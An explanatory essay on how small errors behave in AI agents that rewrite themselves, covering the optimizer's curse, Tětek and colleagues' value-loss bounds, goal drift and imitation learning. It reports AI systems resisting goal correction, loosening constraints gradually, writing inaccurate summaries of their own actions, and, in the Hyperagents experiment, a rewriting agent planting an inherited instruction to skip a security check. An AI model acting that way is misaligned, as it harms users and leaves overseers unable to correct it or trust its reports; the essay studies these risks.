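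A program with wrong beliefs, values or discounting can still make the best choice according to its own calculations, but incomplete search can lead it to choose something worse by its own standard. Tětek and colleagues find that incomplete search is the only one of these four errors that self-modification can make worse over time.

Wrong beliefs are inevitable for an agent that is part of the world it is trying to understand. Demski and Garrabrant point out that such an agent is smaller than its world, so it can't store an accurate, detailed model of it. Bayesian learning normally starts with a list of possible worlds and rules them out as evidence comes in, but this agent's list doesn't include the true world. Programmers can reduce discounting by raising the number γ, but if they chose a low γ to keep the calculation manageable, raising it would make the search less complete.

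Trained systems have a further set of errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) divides the gap between a trained model and the ideal one into three parts. Approximation error arises because a model of limited size can't represent the ideal solution. Estimation error arises because the training data are only a sample of what the model will encounter. Optimization error arises because training stops before it finds the best solution for those data. Larger models would reduce approximation error and longer training would reduce optimization error, but all three errors would be zero only with unlimited resources.

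Estimation error often produces consistent mistakes. Maier and colleagues cite image classifiers that learned to recognise insects partly by the leaves behind them. The classifiers therefore failed when the insects appeared against an unusual background, and training them on more photographs of insects on leaves wouldn't have helped.

Averaging reduces random errors but not systematic ones. If the greenhouse thermometer's readings fluctuate randomly, the program can average 25 of them to get a better estimate. If the thermometer always reads three degrees too high, averaging 25 readings will only make the program more confident in the wrong temperature.

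Random errors can do harm even when they are as likely to make an option look better as worse, because they matter only when they change the agent's choice. Tětek and colleagues give an example with two actions, one worth 1 and the other 0.8. The agent misjudges each by 0.1 in a random direction, with scores capped at 1. One time in four, it underrates the good action and overrates the bad one, so both seem worth 0.9. If it then picks the bad one, it loses 0.2. The opposite pair of errors, which favors the good action, gains it nothing because it would have chosen that action anyway.

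### The optimizer's curse

When an agent chooses the option with the highest estimate, it tends to choose one it has overestimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and proved that it occurs even when every estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average.

The proof is short. Let μ be the true value of an option and V the agent's estimate of it. Call the option with the highest estimate i and the option that is truly best j. Then

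Vᵢ − μᵢ ≥ Vᵢ − μⱼ ≥ Vⱼ − μⱼ.

The first step holds because j is truly at least as good as i, and the second because i has the higher estimate. The last expression is the error in the estimate of one particular option, j, and it averages zero because the estimates are unbiased. So the average error in the estimate of the chosen option is at least zero. In practice this average is nearly always positive, because the agent sometimes chooses an option only because its estimate is too high.

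The overestimate grows with the number of options. If all the options are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the winning estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten, according to pages of Smith and Winkler's paper reproduced in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019). The effect is smaller when one option is clearly better than the others, but it shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, their 2007 correction raised the average overestimate from 0.22 to 0.54 standard deviations, even though the agent picks the best option 73% of the time.

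Suppose the greenhouse program is evaluating ten possible rewrites of its own code. Each would make it worse by 0.5, but the program can only estimate each rewrite's effect, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. It can measure exactly how well its present code works, and it sets that value to 0.

A rewrite looks better than the present code if its error is above 0.5, and the probability of that is about 0.309. The probability that all ten look worse is 0.691¹⁰, or about 0.025, so there is about a 97.5% chance that at least one looks like an improvement, although none is. The highest of the ten estimates averages −0.5 + 1.54 = 1.04, so when the program picks that rewrite, it expects to gain about 1 but loses 0.5.

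Satisficing doesn't help. If the program examined the rewrites one at a time and accepted the first that looked better than its present code, it would still make a harmful change 97.5% of the time. If it made the same error in rating all ten rewrites, the chance that any of them would look better would fall to 31%, though whenever one looked better, all ten would.

If the program had to adopt one of the ten rewrites and had no reason to trust some estimates more than others, the rewrite with the highest estimate would still be the best bet, even though it would probably turn out worse than estimated. The curse can lead to a bad choice when some estimates are more reliable than others. A commenter on Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) showed this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labeled 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each but have unreliable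 labels, the highest of which is 60. Someone who trusts the labels will take the box labeled 60 and get five fewer coins than the accurately labeled box holds. A program considering whether to rewrite itself is in a similar position, because it has long experience of its present code and only guesses about the alternatives.

### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about an option's value rather than as the value itself. Before looking at the estimates, the agent needs a prior, which is a probability distribution for how good options of this kind tend to be. It then combines the prior with the estimate using Bayes' rule. If both are normally distributed, the revised estimate is

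m + w(V − m), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

Here m is the mean of the prior, τ is its standard deviation, and σ is the standard deviation of the estimation error. The revision pulls every estimate towards m, so statisticians call it shrinkage. A less reliable estimate has a smaller w and is pulled more strongly.

Suppose the program's prior has a standard deviation of 0.5. Then w = 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, so the program keeps only a fifth of the distance between the estimate and m. The results depend heavily on m:

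| What the program assumes about a typical rewrite | An estimate of 1.04 becomes | It adopts a rewrite if the estimate is above | Chance of a harmful change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no shrinkage) | 1.04 | 0 | 97.5% |
| Worse by 0.5 | −0.19 | 2 | 6% |
| No better or worse | 0.21 | 0 | 97.5% |
| Better by 0.5 | 0.61 | −2 | Almost 100% |

If the program correctly assumes how much rewrites help or harm on average, shrinkage cuts the chance of a harmful change from 97.5% to 6%. If it assumes that rewrites make no difference on average, shrinkage moves its estimates closer to zero but doesn't change any decisions, because positive estimates stay positive. If it assumes that rewrites help on average, shrinkage makes its decisions worse.

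A pessimistic prior can also cause errors, by making the program reject rewrites that would improve it. With the prior in the second row, the program would reject about 93% of rewrites that were truly better by 0.5.

Even a sound prior doesn't prevent individual mistakes. Suppose the true values of rewrites really do vary around −0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, as the program assumes. Its revised estimates will then be right on average, even for the rewrites it chooses, so the curse is gone. But if a rewrite has an estimate of 2.5, the revised estimate is only 0.1. The program is right to adopt the rewrite because the revised estimate is positive, but there is still about a 41% chance that the rewrite is harmful.

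Ben-Haim objects to the Bayesian remedy by asking "where do you get these pdf's?", meaning the probability distributions it requires. One answer is past experience. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025), a paper about the experiments companies use to test product changes, says that priors based on data have given better results than taking estimates at face value, at least in specific settings. It also warns that Bayesian analysis is sensitive to the choice of prior, arguably even more so when people select the results that look best. A program that has revised its watering rules fifty times might have enough data to form a good prior for the next revision, but it would have much less to go on for the first rewrite of its planning code.

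Ben-Haim discusses an alternative that needs no prior, a cautious version of Simon's satisficing. The agent sets a minimum acceptable result and chooses the option that would still reach it under the largest estimation errors. If the greenhouse program requires only the result its present code delivers, it will always keep that code, because it knows the code's value exactly and no estimation error can affect it. It will consider a rewrite only if it requires something better, so its choice depends on the minimum, which someone still has to set.

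### Can an agent reason its way out?

An agent that knows about the optimizer's curse could try to correct for it by combining its estimates with a prior. If the prior is correct, the revised estimates already take into account everything the agent learned from the original ones, and picking the highest doesn't introduce a new bias. So one commenter on Muehlhauser's post wasn't quite right to object that the correction merely produces a new set of estimates with the same problem. But the objection does apply if the agent has estimated the prior itself, as another commenter pointed out, worrying that the remedy could at worst hide old mistakes.

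More testing helps if the errors are random. If the program tested each of its ten rewrites 25 times, with independent errors, and averaged the results, the standard deviation of the error would fall from 1 to 0.2 and the chance of a harmful change would drop to 6%, even without a prior. It could save effort by retesting only the rewrites that looked best. But suppose it ran every test in summer, when each rewrite looks better by 1 than it would over the whole year. The estimates would centre on +0.5, and after 25 tests of each rewrite the program would be almost certain to make a harmful change. It wouldn't notice the problem unless it suspected that the season mattered, and it might have no reason to.

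More thinking can even cause an error. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows its own source code and can take either $5 or $10. Before acting, it searches for a proof of how much it would get in each case. Suppose it found a proof of the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". It would then take the $5, which would make the first half true. The second half would also be true, because the agent doesn't take the $10 and formal logic counts an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false. So a proof of the statement would make the statement true, and by a result in logic called Löb's theorem, this is enough to show that a proof exists. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the $5. If it had stopped searching earlier, it would have taken the $10 by default. This mistake depends on a particular way of reasoning about one's own actions,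 so other agents may not make it, but this agent can't correct it by thinking longer.

In Tětek and colleagues' model, an agent that knows the size of its own errors isn't necessarily safer, because its reasoning about those errors could fall short by the same ε as the rest of its reasoning. They suggest studying whether agents would be more reluctant to modify themselves if they could reason more precisely about their own limits than about the rest of the world.

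That kind of precision is plausible in some cases. The greenhouse program may find it much easier to count how many of its past rewrites failed than to predict what the next one will do. It could use the count to set a simple rule, such as rejecting any rewrite with an estimate below 3. In the example with ten harmful rewrites, this would reduce the chance of a bad change to about 0.2%, but it would also reject nearly every real improvement. The program has to apply the rule before it starts comparing options. If it can instead weigh the rule against a rewrite's apparent benefits, it has to estimate the rule's value, and it will still choose a rewrite that it has overestimated by enough.

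## Can errors of bounded size ruin an agent that can rewrite itself?

Tětek and colleagues studied four imperfect agents, each with a different kind of error, in Everitt and colleagues' model of self-modification. They showed that only incomplete search can get worse as an agent rewrites itself.

These agents are compared by value loss, which is how much less value an agent achieves than the best possible agent starting from the same state of the world. Discounting restarts at each step, so value loss measured at step 500 counts a loss at that step in full. With γ = 0.99, an agent can achieve, and therefore lose, at most 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

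### Four imperfect agents

| Agent | Its flaw | Bound on value loss at step t | With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-optimizer | Its first choice falls short of the best one by up to ε | min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ)) | 0.01 at step 1, 100 from step 918 |
| ε-misaligned | Its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step | 2ε/(1−γ) | 2 at every step |
| ε-ignorant | Its probabilities for the next observation are wrong by up to ε | 2/(1−γ) − 2/(1−γ(1−ε)) | 99.5 at every step |
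| Impatient | Its discount factor γ is below the correct one, γ* | About (2γ*^k − 1)/(1−γ*), where k is the number of steps after which γ^k falls to one half | 867 out of 1,000 at every step, if γ* = 0.999 |

Only the ε-optimizer's bound contains t.

### Why the ε-optimizer's bound grows

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose that at step t the agent can expect to achieve δ less than the best possible agent could. At step 1, it could have chosen a different plan, which is to do exactly what it will in fact do until step t and to act perfectly from then on. Measured at step 1, that plan is better than the agent's actual plan by γ^(t−1)δ, because the improvement lies t − 1 steps in the future. But the agent's first choice falls short of the best one by at most ε. So γ^(t−1)δ ≤ ε, which means

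δ ≤ ε/γ^(t−1).

The loss also can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), because that is the most the agent has to lose. Setting ε = 0 makes δ zero at every step, which recovers Theorem 16, the guarantee for perfect agents.

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 0.027 at step 100 and 1.5 at step 500, and it reaches the maximum of 100 near step 918. Halving ε delays the maximum by only 69 steps, because 0.99⁶⁹ is about one half. To keep the loss at step 1,000 below 1, a designer would need an ε of about 0.00004. To do the same at step 10,000, ε would have to be around 10⁻⁴⁴.

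The more heavily the agent discounts the future, the sooner the bound reaches its maximum. If ε is always one ten-thousandth of the most the agent could achieve, this happens at step 89 with γ = 0.9, step 918 with γ = 0.99, and step 9,207 with γ = 0.999.

Tětek and colleagues also constructed an agent that loses nearly as much as the bound allows. In the greenhouse example, suppose a day scores 1 if the program waters and 0 if it doesn't, and a missed day does no lasting damage. Policy 1 waters and selects policy 2, which waters and selects policy 3, and so on through policy 917. From policy 918 on, each policy still selects the next, but none waters.

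On the first day, the program's choice falls short of the best one by 100 × 0.99⁹¹⁷, or about 0.0099, which is just within the limit of 0.01. At any step t up to 918, the value loss is 100 × 0.99^(918−t). That loss is within 1% of the bound, and the gap comes only from rounding to whole days.

The bound is an average over everything the agent might observe, so the loss in a particular case can be far larger and come much sooner. Suppose an alarm has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sounding on the first day, and the program's next action then decides whether every later day scores 1 or 0. The program could adopt a policy that handles an ordinary day perfectly and responds to the alarm in the worst way. If the alarm sounds, the program loses 99 almost at once. Its average loss is only 0.0099, so adopting this policy is again within the limit of 0.01. (Tětek and colleagues give this example with the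 common and rare observations swapped, which would put the loss far above ε.) The limit therefore allows a disaster that is either far away or very unlikely.

### How gradual is this?

The phrase "gradual misalignment" fits the chain of policies in the sense that value loss rises smoothly from 0.01 to 100. But an owner who visited the greenhouse every evening would see the program water perfectly for 917 days and then stop for good. Value loss rises before then only because the day the watering stops is getting closer, and half of the rise comes in the last 69 days.

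The first policy selects a successor that leads to the whole loss, and each later policy only fails to repair it, so errors don't accumulate along the chain either. In effect, the program is allowed one fixed amount of discounted error, and all of it falls in the distant future, where a discounted error of 0.01 does the most damage.

The same allowance could also cover a gradual decline. Suppose the program loses 0.00005 of the day's score on the first day, and the daily loss grows by 0.5% a day. It loses 0.007 on day 1,001, 0.09 on day 1,501, and everything by about day 1,990. Measured on the first day, these losses total a little under 0.01, so the program's first choice is within the limit. An agent could decline like this without breaking the guarantee, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it, and the agent that actually reaches the bound changes its behaviour overnight.

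### Errors of knowledge don't grow, but they can be large

Suppose an agent optimizes perfectly but its knowledge is slightly wrong. If its estimate of every plan is within x of the truth, it can underrate the best plan by x and overrate a worse one by x, so it may pick a plan that is worse by up to 2x. This explains the factor of 2 in two of the bounds. The agent never adopts a successor that looks even slightly worse by its own calculations, so rewriting itself adds nothing to the loss, and the bound is the same at step 10,000 as at step 1.

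The bound on the misaligned agent's loss is modest. Suppose one way of watering is worth 1 a day and another 0.98, but the program's utility function gives both 0.99, an error of 0.01 each. The two methods then tie, so the program may choose the worse one every day, losing 0.02 a day and 2 in total. If each error is instead randomly positive or negative, independently each time, the average loss in one example is 0.5, a quarter of the worst case.

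The ignorant agent can lose far more. Suppose the greenhouse has two boilers, and the plants score 1 a day until a boiler fails and 0 forever after. One boiler never fails, and the other has a 2% chance of failing each day the program uses it. The program believes that both have a 1% chance, so it is wrong by only 0.01 about each. It may therefore use the bad boiler every day. If it does, it has an even chance of losing the plants by day 35, and its expected total is about 33 out of 100.

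Apart from the boilers, this example is Tětek and colleagues' own, and the agent in it loses about 67. Their bound for the same numbers is 99.5, so the worst case lies between these two figures. A 1% error does so much damage because the agent repeats it at every step. After t steps, the probability that the agent's forecast differs from the truth can be as high as 1 − (1 − ε)^t, which passes one half at step 69.

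*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) derives the same formula for a standard problem in machine learning, which is to work out how far off a plan's estimated value can be when the model of the world is slightly wrong. With the numbers above, the estimate for a single plan can be off by 49.75, which Lobel and Parr prove is the exact worst case. The older bound would have given 99. Doubling 49.75 for the choice between two plans gives Tětek and colleagues' 99.5. Lobel and Parr also extend the result to tasks of fixed length without discounting, so these losses don't depend on the discount factor. The same 1% error can put the estimate off by 37 out of 100 over 100 steps, and by 900 out of 1,000 over 1,000 steps.

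The impatient agent goes wrong when it has to choose between good results soon and good results later. Suppose one plan gives 69 perfect days and then nothing, and another gives 69 days of nothing and then perfect days forever. With γ = 0.99 the two are almost exactly equal, and the program slightly prefers the 69 perfect days. If the correct factor is 0.999, that plan is worth 67 and the other 933, so the program gives up about 867 out of a possible 1,000. (The simplified formula in the paper has a sign error in the exponent, which the table above corrects.)

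So a constant bound can still be large. Tětek and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify "seems less dangerous" for agents with faulty knowledge, and they are right, because it adds nothing to the harm that the faulty knowledge already does. But on the first day, the ignorant agent can already lose most of what it has to gain, while the ε-optimizer can lose only 0.01. The ε-optimizer's ε also limits its shortfall over the entire discounted future, whereas the ignorant agent's ε limits an error that recurs at every step.

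An agent with all four flaws can lose up to the sum of the four bounds, and a designer can sometimes reduce that sum by changing the agent's discount factor, γ. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 cuts the bound for a 1% belief error from 99.5% of the maximum to about 17%. But it also makes the agent more impatient, and an ε-optimizer with ε = 0.01 could then collapse at step 67 instead of step 918.

### A guarantee for the first decision only

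The ε-optimizer's guarantee limits how far its first choice can fall short of the best one, judged on the first day. It doesn't directly limit how far later choices, such as those of policy 2 or policy 500, can fall short when judged on the day they are made. In the watering chain, policy 2 falls short by 0.01004, slightly more than the limit. Policy 500 falls short by 1.5, or 150 times the limit, because it doesn't start a policy that waters forever, though it could.

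The growth disappears if we require every policy in the chain to choose within ε of the best option available to it at its step. In this model, past edits don't affect the world or the scoring, so the best option at step 500 is as good as if the agent had never edited itself. The value loss at step 500 is the amount by which policy 500 falls short of that option, so it is at most ε. Tětek and colleagues include this result in the second half of their theorem.

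The stronger requirement also limits the undiscounted loss. Let Lₜ be the value loss at step t and dₜ the score that the watering program loses on day t. Then Lₜ = dₜ + γLₜ₊₁, so dₜ = Lₜ − γLₜ₊₁. If no Lₜ exceeds ε, the daily losses over a year add up to at most ε + 364(1 − γ)ε. With the usual numbers, that is about 0.05 out of a possible 365.

Game theorists had already distinguished these two standards. *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria* (Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson, 2003) contrasts an older definition, which discounts every shortfall back to the start of the game, with a new one, which measures it at the moment of the decision. One of its examples is close to the watering chain. In each period a player can continue, which has a payoff of 0, or stop, which ends the game with a payoff of −1, so the player should never stop. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ε = 0.01, a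 player who plans to stop in period 459 is acting almost rationally by the older definition, because a loss of 1 that far away counts for less than 0.01 at the start. By the newer definition, stopping loses 1 whenever the player does it, so the plan fails for any ε below 1. The two definitions agree if there is no discounting. They also agree if ε is zero, which is why Theorem 16 could protect a perfect agent forever with an assumption about its first policy alone.

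Tětek and colleagues' claim that the error is bounded at every step is true only if we measure every error from the first day. If we measure each error on the day it happens, the bound holds only at the start.

The difference also matters for self-modification. A program that can't rewrite itself could contain the rule "water for 917 days, then stop", and its first choice would be within 0.01 of the best one too. Tětek and colleagues state that a fixed agent's guarantee stays the same over time, which is correct only if the guarantee covers every decision. It is reasonable to assume this of a fixed agent, because the same search procedure makes every choice, and if it is good to within ε today, it may well be just as good next year. An agent that can rewrite itself may replace the search procedure, and then evidence about the old one is no longer a reason to trust the agent's later decisions.

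The stronger requirement doesn't prevent irreversible damage. Suppose the program makes a choice today that will kill every plant in sixty days, and nothing can save them. Every later policy then has zero value loss, because even the best possible agent couldn't save or revive the plants. In the watering chain, by contrast, any policy could end the loss by watering again.

### Can anyone guarantee the successors?

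A designer who wants the stronger guarantee must find a way to check successors that don't exist yet. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI systems that revise their own methods of improvement, and warns that such revisions can invalidate earlier tests. It describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites both a second agent and its own rewriting procedure. The experimenters planted tasks that rewarded skipping a security check on websites, and the rewriting agent added a standing instruction to skip it. Later versions inherited the instruction and kept writing insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean ones.

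*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no program that always finishes can approve every rewrite that improves an agent and nothing else. If such a checker existed, someone could write an update that runs the checker on its own code, then behaves badly if approved and well if rejected, so the checker would be wrong either way. A more cautious checker could approve only updates that come with a proof that they are improvements. It would never approve a bad update, but it would miss infinitely many good ones.

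Real tests avoid this trap by setting a time limit, but Moser and colleagues show that an agent can then get worse while every update passes. Suppose a program can solve all 100 tasks in a test but exceeds the time limit on each, so it scores 0. The first update makes it fast at one task and unable to solve another. Its score rises to 1, but it can now solve only 99 tasks. After fifty such updates, it scores 50 and can solve only 50 tasks.

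Unlike the watering chain, this decline is gradual, since every update does some new harm. It also doesn't require discounting. Checking each successor didn't help because the check compared it only with its predecessor, using a score that ignored slow but correct answers. Tětek and colleagues' stronger requirement compares each choice with the best one available and uses the correct utility function, so it would rule out these updates if each lost more than ε. Moser and colleagues suggest periodically repeating the test with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss. They don't know how fast an agent could get worse if it adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

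*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) studies how self-modification can also destroy the guarantee that what an agent learns from examples will hold for new cases. The guarantee survives if the whole range of predictors that the agent could reach by modifying itself stays limited in its capacity to fit data. This condition concerns learning and doesn't establish whether the agent's goals change.

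### What the result depends on

Tětek and colleagues say that their results don't imply that every such agent will do this badly. They studied the worst case because they wanted to know whether a designer could have a formal guarantee. That is a sensible standard for a powerful system, but the worst case is a poor prediction of how a typical one will perform.

Suppose the watering program runs a small risk each day of adopting a rewrite that makes it stop watering for good, instead of stopping on a set date. If the risk is one in a million, the expected loss measured on the first day is about 0.01, so this program uses up the same allowance as the chain. But it has only a 0.1% chance of having stopped by step 918, and that chance would take nearly 1,900 years to reach one half. Tětek and colleagues suggest studying errors that vary in size, with large ones being rarer, and expect this to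 change the analysis significantly. They suspect that many realistic models would still show exponential decline over long periods, but say this intuition needs checking. *Rationality in current era*, a 2022 survey, mentions all four flaws before reporting an exponential decrease in performance, although only one of them can produce that decrease.

**Discounting.** In slides for a 2021 workshop on AI safety, Tětek and colleagues name exponential discounting as "the culprit" and call for alternatives to it. But discounting causes the problem only in combination with the agent's errors. A perfect optimizer with γ = 0.99 would never adopt the watering chain, because that would mean a loss of 0.0099. An agent that errs by up to ε can adopt the chain, because discounting can shrink the loss from a distant disaster to less than ε.

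Without discounting, this growth disappears. If the program has to run for 1,000 days and every day counts equally, the proof above has no factor of γ^(t−1), so the value loss on any day is at most ε. Tětek and colleagues list this case as future work, but their argument already settles it for this simple model. However, an agent that counts every day equally has to plan for the entire period to within ε, and designers often introduce discounting because they can't achieve that.

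The model includes no one who could repair the agent, and Tětek and colleagues take their result as one more reason to study how people could correct powerful systems. If the owner reinstalled the original program every 100 days, and it met its guarantee each time, the program would never get past the early steps, where the bound is below 0.03. Correcting the program only after it misbehaves would be less reliable. In the watering chain, the program does not misbehave for 917 days, so the owner could prevent the collapse only by finding the flaw in the code.

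The agent's stored goal, a utility function, never changes in this model. Policy 918 doesn't water, but the utility function still gives watered days a higher score. The same calculations would describe a program with a good goal and a pump that breaks on day 918.

But the theorem doesn't rule out a change of goal. Everitt and colleagues pointed out that any policy is optimal for some utility function, at least for an agent that can't modify itself further. A program that could edit its goal on the first day might therefore replace "keep the plants watered" with "water until day 917, then stop", and its first choice would still be within 0.01 of the best one. A small error would have allowed this change to the stored goal, but it would be a single edit, and nobody would notice it in the program's behaviour for two and a half years.

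## Do small errors add up, cancel out or get corrected?

The watering program loses everything because of one choice on its first day. People who worry about goal drift are usually thinking instead of many slight changes to a goal that add up to a large one. Whether such changes add up depends on how each one combines with earlier ones.

Suppose the greenhouse program's utility function gives some weight to saving water, and the program may change that weight slightly by mistake each time it rewrites itself. Let x be the distance between the current weight and the one the owner chose, scaled so that the program would let the plants die to save water once x reaches 1. Real goals are more complicated than a single number, so this is only an illustration.

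### Random errors, steady bias and correction

If the errors are random, some raise the weight and others lower it, so they partly cancel. If they are also independent and have a typical size of σ, the weight will be about σ√n from its starting point after n rewrites, because the variances add up to nσ² and the typical distance is the square root of that sum. With σ = 0.01, 10,000 rewrites move the weight by about 1, compared with 100 if every error went in the same direction.

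A constant bias adds up. If every rewrite adds b to the weight, n rewrites move it by bn. A bias of 0.001 is only a tenth the size of random errors of 0.01, but over 10,000 rewrites it moves the weight by 10. To detect this bias among the random errors, an auditor would have to average about 400 rewrites, and by then the bias would have moved the weight by 0.4. Because of the optimizer's curse, an agent that always picks the rewrite with the highest estimate can turn random errors of judgment into such a bias.

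Now suppose that each rewrite also removes a fraction k of whatever deviation has built up:

new x = (1 − k) × old x + new error.

If no error is larger than ε and x starts at 0, x never exceeds ε/k. At that distance, the correction removes k × ε/k = ε, which is the most the next error can add. The table shows typical distances with σ = 0.01, b = 0.001 and a correction of 1% per rewrite.

| | After 100 rewrites | After 10,000 | After 1,000,000 |
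|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Constant bias | 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Random errors, with correction | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Constant bias, with correction | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the long run, the correction does more good than a large reduction in the errors. Without it, a bias ten times smaller would still bring x to 1, but after 10,000 rewrites instead of 1,000. The correction has to be strong enough, though. If it removed only 0.01% of the deviation each time, the bias would eventually carry x to 10, and the plants would die long before that.

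Errors can also compound. If each rewrite made the existing deviation 1% larger, a single error of 0.01 would grow to 1 after 463 rewrites, even if the program never made another mistake. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could happen in AI systems that learn from their own records. An agent writes an inaccurate summary of what it did, builds reusable skills on that summary, and then takes the apparent success of those skills as evidence that the summary was right. The paper adds that checking for cumulative harm requires examining the intermediate versions as well as the last one.

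### What could pull a goal back?

Experience can correct a mistake about means. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) point out in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that an agent whose tactic fails can update its model of the world and try again.

Observations don't correct a goal in the same way. If the program's utility function has come to put too much weight on saving water, the program will observe full tanks and wilting plants and score them as a good result. It could look up the weight the owner originally chose, but it would act on that information only if its goal already included doing what the owner wanted.

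An agent's reasons for protecting its goal don't correct past drift either. Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments apply to whatever goal the agent has now, so a program at x = 0.3 has a reason to avoid both a change to 0.4 and a change back to 0. Goal protection can make errors smaller or rarer, but it makes past errors harder to undo.

Correction needs a reference point that doesn't move with the goal, such as a stored copy of the original utility function or an owner who remembers what they wanted. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a study of whether advanced AI could preserve a set of values for millions of years, suggests frequently resetting AI systems to a well-tested state. In the model above, a reset corresponds to k = 1 because it removes the whole deviation at once. *AGI and Lock-in* also warns that an AI might store its values as people seem to, in a mixture of heuristics, intuitions and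 habits of thought. New experience could then shift the values, and it would be harder to reset them without erasing what the agent had learned.

A reference point that moves provides much less protection, which is how the AI that loosened a constraint by 5% at a time could lose most of it without ever breaking its limit. If the reference is wrong from the start, correction makes matters worse. Suppose the owner mistyped the weight in the backup copy, so that it is off by 0.5. Correction will then steadily move a program that starts with the right weight towards the wrong one.

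### Errors that shrink when the goal is fixed

Dynamic programming is a planning method in which an agent estimates the value of each situation, or "state", from the states that could follow it. A state's value is the discounted total payoff that the best policy would collect from there on. For each available action, the agent adds the immediate payoff to the discount factor γ times its estimate for the next state. The highest result becomes its new estimate for the current state.

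Multiplying by γ shrinks old errors. If the old estimates were wrong by up to 1 and γ is 0.99, they contribute an error of at most 0.99 to the new ones, so each update removes at least 1% of the worst old error. If each update also introduces a new error of at most ε, the total error eventually settles at or below ε/(1 − γ). This is the same formula as for a corrected goal, with k = 1 − γ.

These errors matter only if they lead to bad choices. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, worked out how bad the choices can be. Suppose every estimate is within e of the true value, and the agent always takes the action that looks best. Then the agent's loss, L, compared with the best possible policy, satisfies

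L ≤ 2γe/(1 − γ).

To see why, take the state in which the agent has the most to lose, a loss of L. If the agent underrates the best option and overrates another, the two errors can add up, making its choice there worse by up to 2γe. The agent then arrives in a new state, where it can lose at most L, discounted to γL. So L ≤ 2γe + γL, and rearranging gives the bound.

With γ = 0.99 and estimates within 0.01 of the truth, the agent loses at most 1.98 out of a possible 100. To keep its estimates that accurate through endless updates, it has to limit the new error in each update to 0.0001. If each update could add 0.01, the estimates could be wrong by 1 and the bound would be 198, which is more than the agent could possibly lose. The lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* say that the bound is probably loose, so typical losses may be much smaller.

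Singh and Yee also warn that a small discounted loss may not mean the agent nearly succeeded, since a policy that never reaches the goal could also have one.

In this result, the payoffs are fixed, and the estimates move towards the values that those payoffs determine. Singh and Yee extend the result to an agent whose stored payoffs are wrong by up to δ, which adds 2δ/(1 − γ) to the bound. A constant error of 0.01 in the payoffs adds 2. But if each update also shifted the payoffs by 0.0001 in the same direction, they would be wrong by 0.5 after 5,000 updates. The extra term would then be 100, which is at least as much as the agent could lose. The agent's value estimates would still improve after every update, but as estimates of the value of pursuing a different goal.

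So dynamic programming supports the limited conclusion that an agent can keep making small estimation errors forever without getting steadily worse, as long as none of them changes what it counts as a payoff. Mastin and Jaillet mention similar bounds for undiscounted problems of fixed length, so not every result of this kind depends on discounting.

### Errors that compound when an agent copies an expert

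In imitation learning, a program learns a task from records of what an expert did. It may copy the expert almost perfectly in the situations those records cover. But a mistake may put it in a situation the expert never faced, where it has had no training and is more likely to make another mistake. That could take it even further from the situations in the records.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the performance guarantee for a program trained to imitate an expert worsens with the square of the task's length. If the program errs with an average probability of ε in the situations the expert encounters, and the penalty at each step is at most 1, then its total penalty over T steps can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε.

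Suppose ε is 0.001 and the task has 100 steps. The program should average 0.1 mistakes per run. In the worst case, all the risk falls on the first step, so one run in ten goes wrong immediately and stays wrong for all 100 steps. The average loss is then 10 steps, which is T²ε. If the program always recovered at once, the average loss would be only 0.1 steps. For a task of 1,000 steps, the average loss would be 1,000 steps in the worst case and 1 step with immediate recovery.

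Mistakes can pile up even when some of them cancel. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen that can be adapted to the greenhouse. The program is supposed to water every other day, and it decides by checking whether it watered yesterday. Each day there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it does the opposite of what this rule requires. After such a slip, its schedule is a day out until another slip corrects it. The program slips only once in 1,000 days on average, but according to the paper's formula, it will be wrong on about 4.7 of the first 100 days and 284 of the first 1,000. In the long run it is wrong half the time.

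Their remedy, called DAgger, trains the program on the situations it gets itself into. The program performs the task while the trainers record every state it reaches. The expert then says what they would have done in each state, and the program learns from these answers together with all the earlier data. After several rounds, the data include examples of how to recover from the program's own typical mistakes. In tests on a car-racing game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger did better than earlier methods.

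The improved guarantee is that, over a task of T steps, the program's total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most uTε. Here ε is the program's error rate in the states that it reaches itself, and u is the most that one mistake can add to the penalty if the expert takes over straight afterwards. In the proof, the expert starts by performing all the steps, and the program then takes them over one at a time. Each handover adds at most u times the chance of a mistake at that step, and these chances add up to Tε. If u is 5, ε is 0.001 and the task has 1,000 steps, the program's penalty is at most 5 higher than the expert's.

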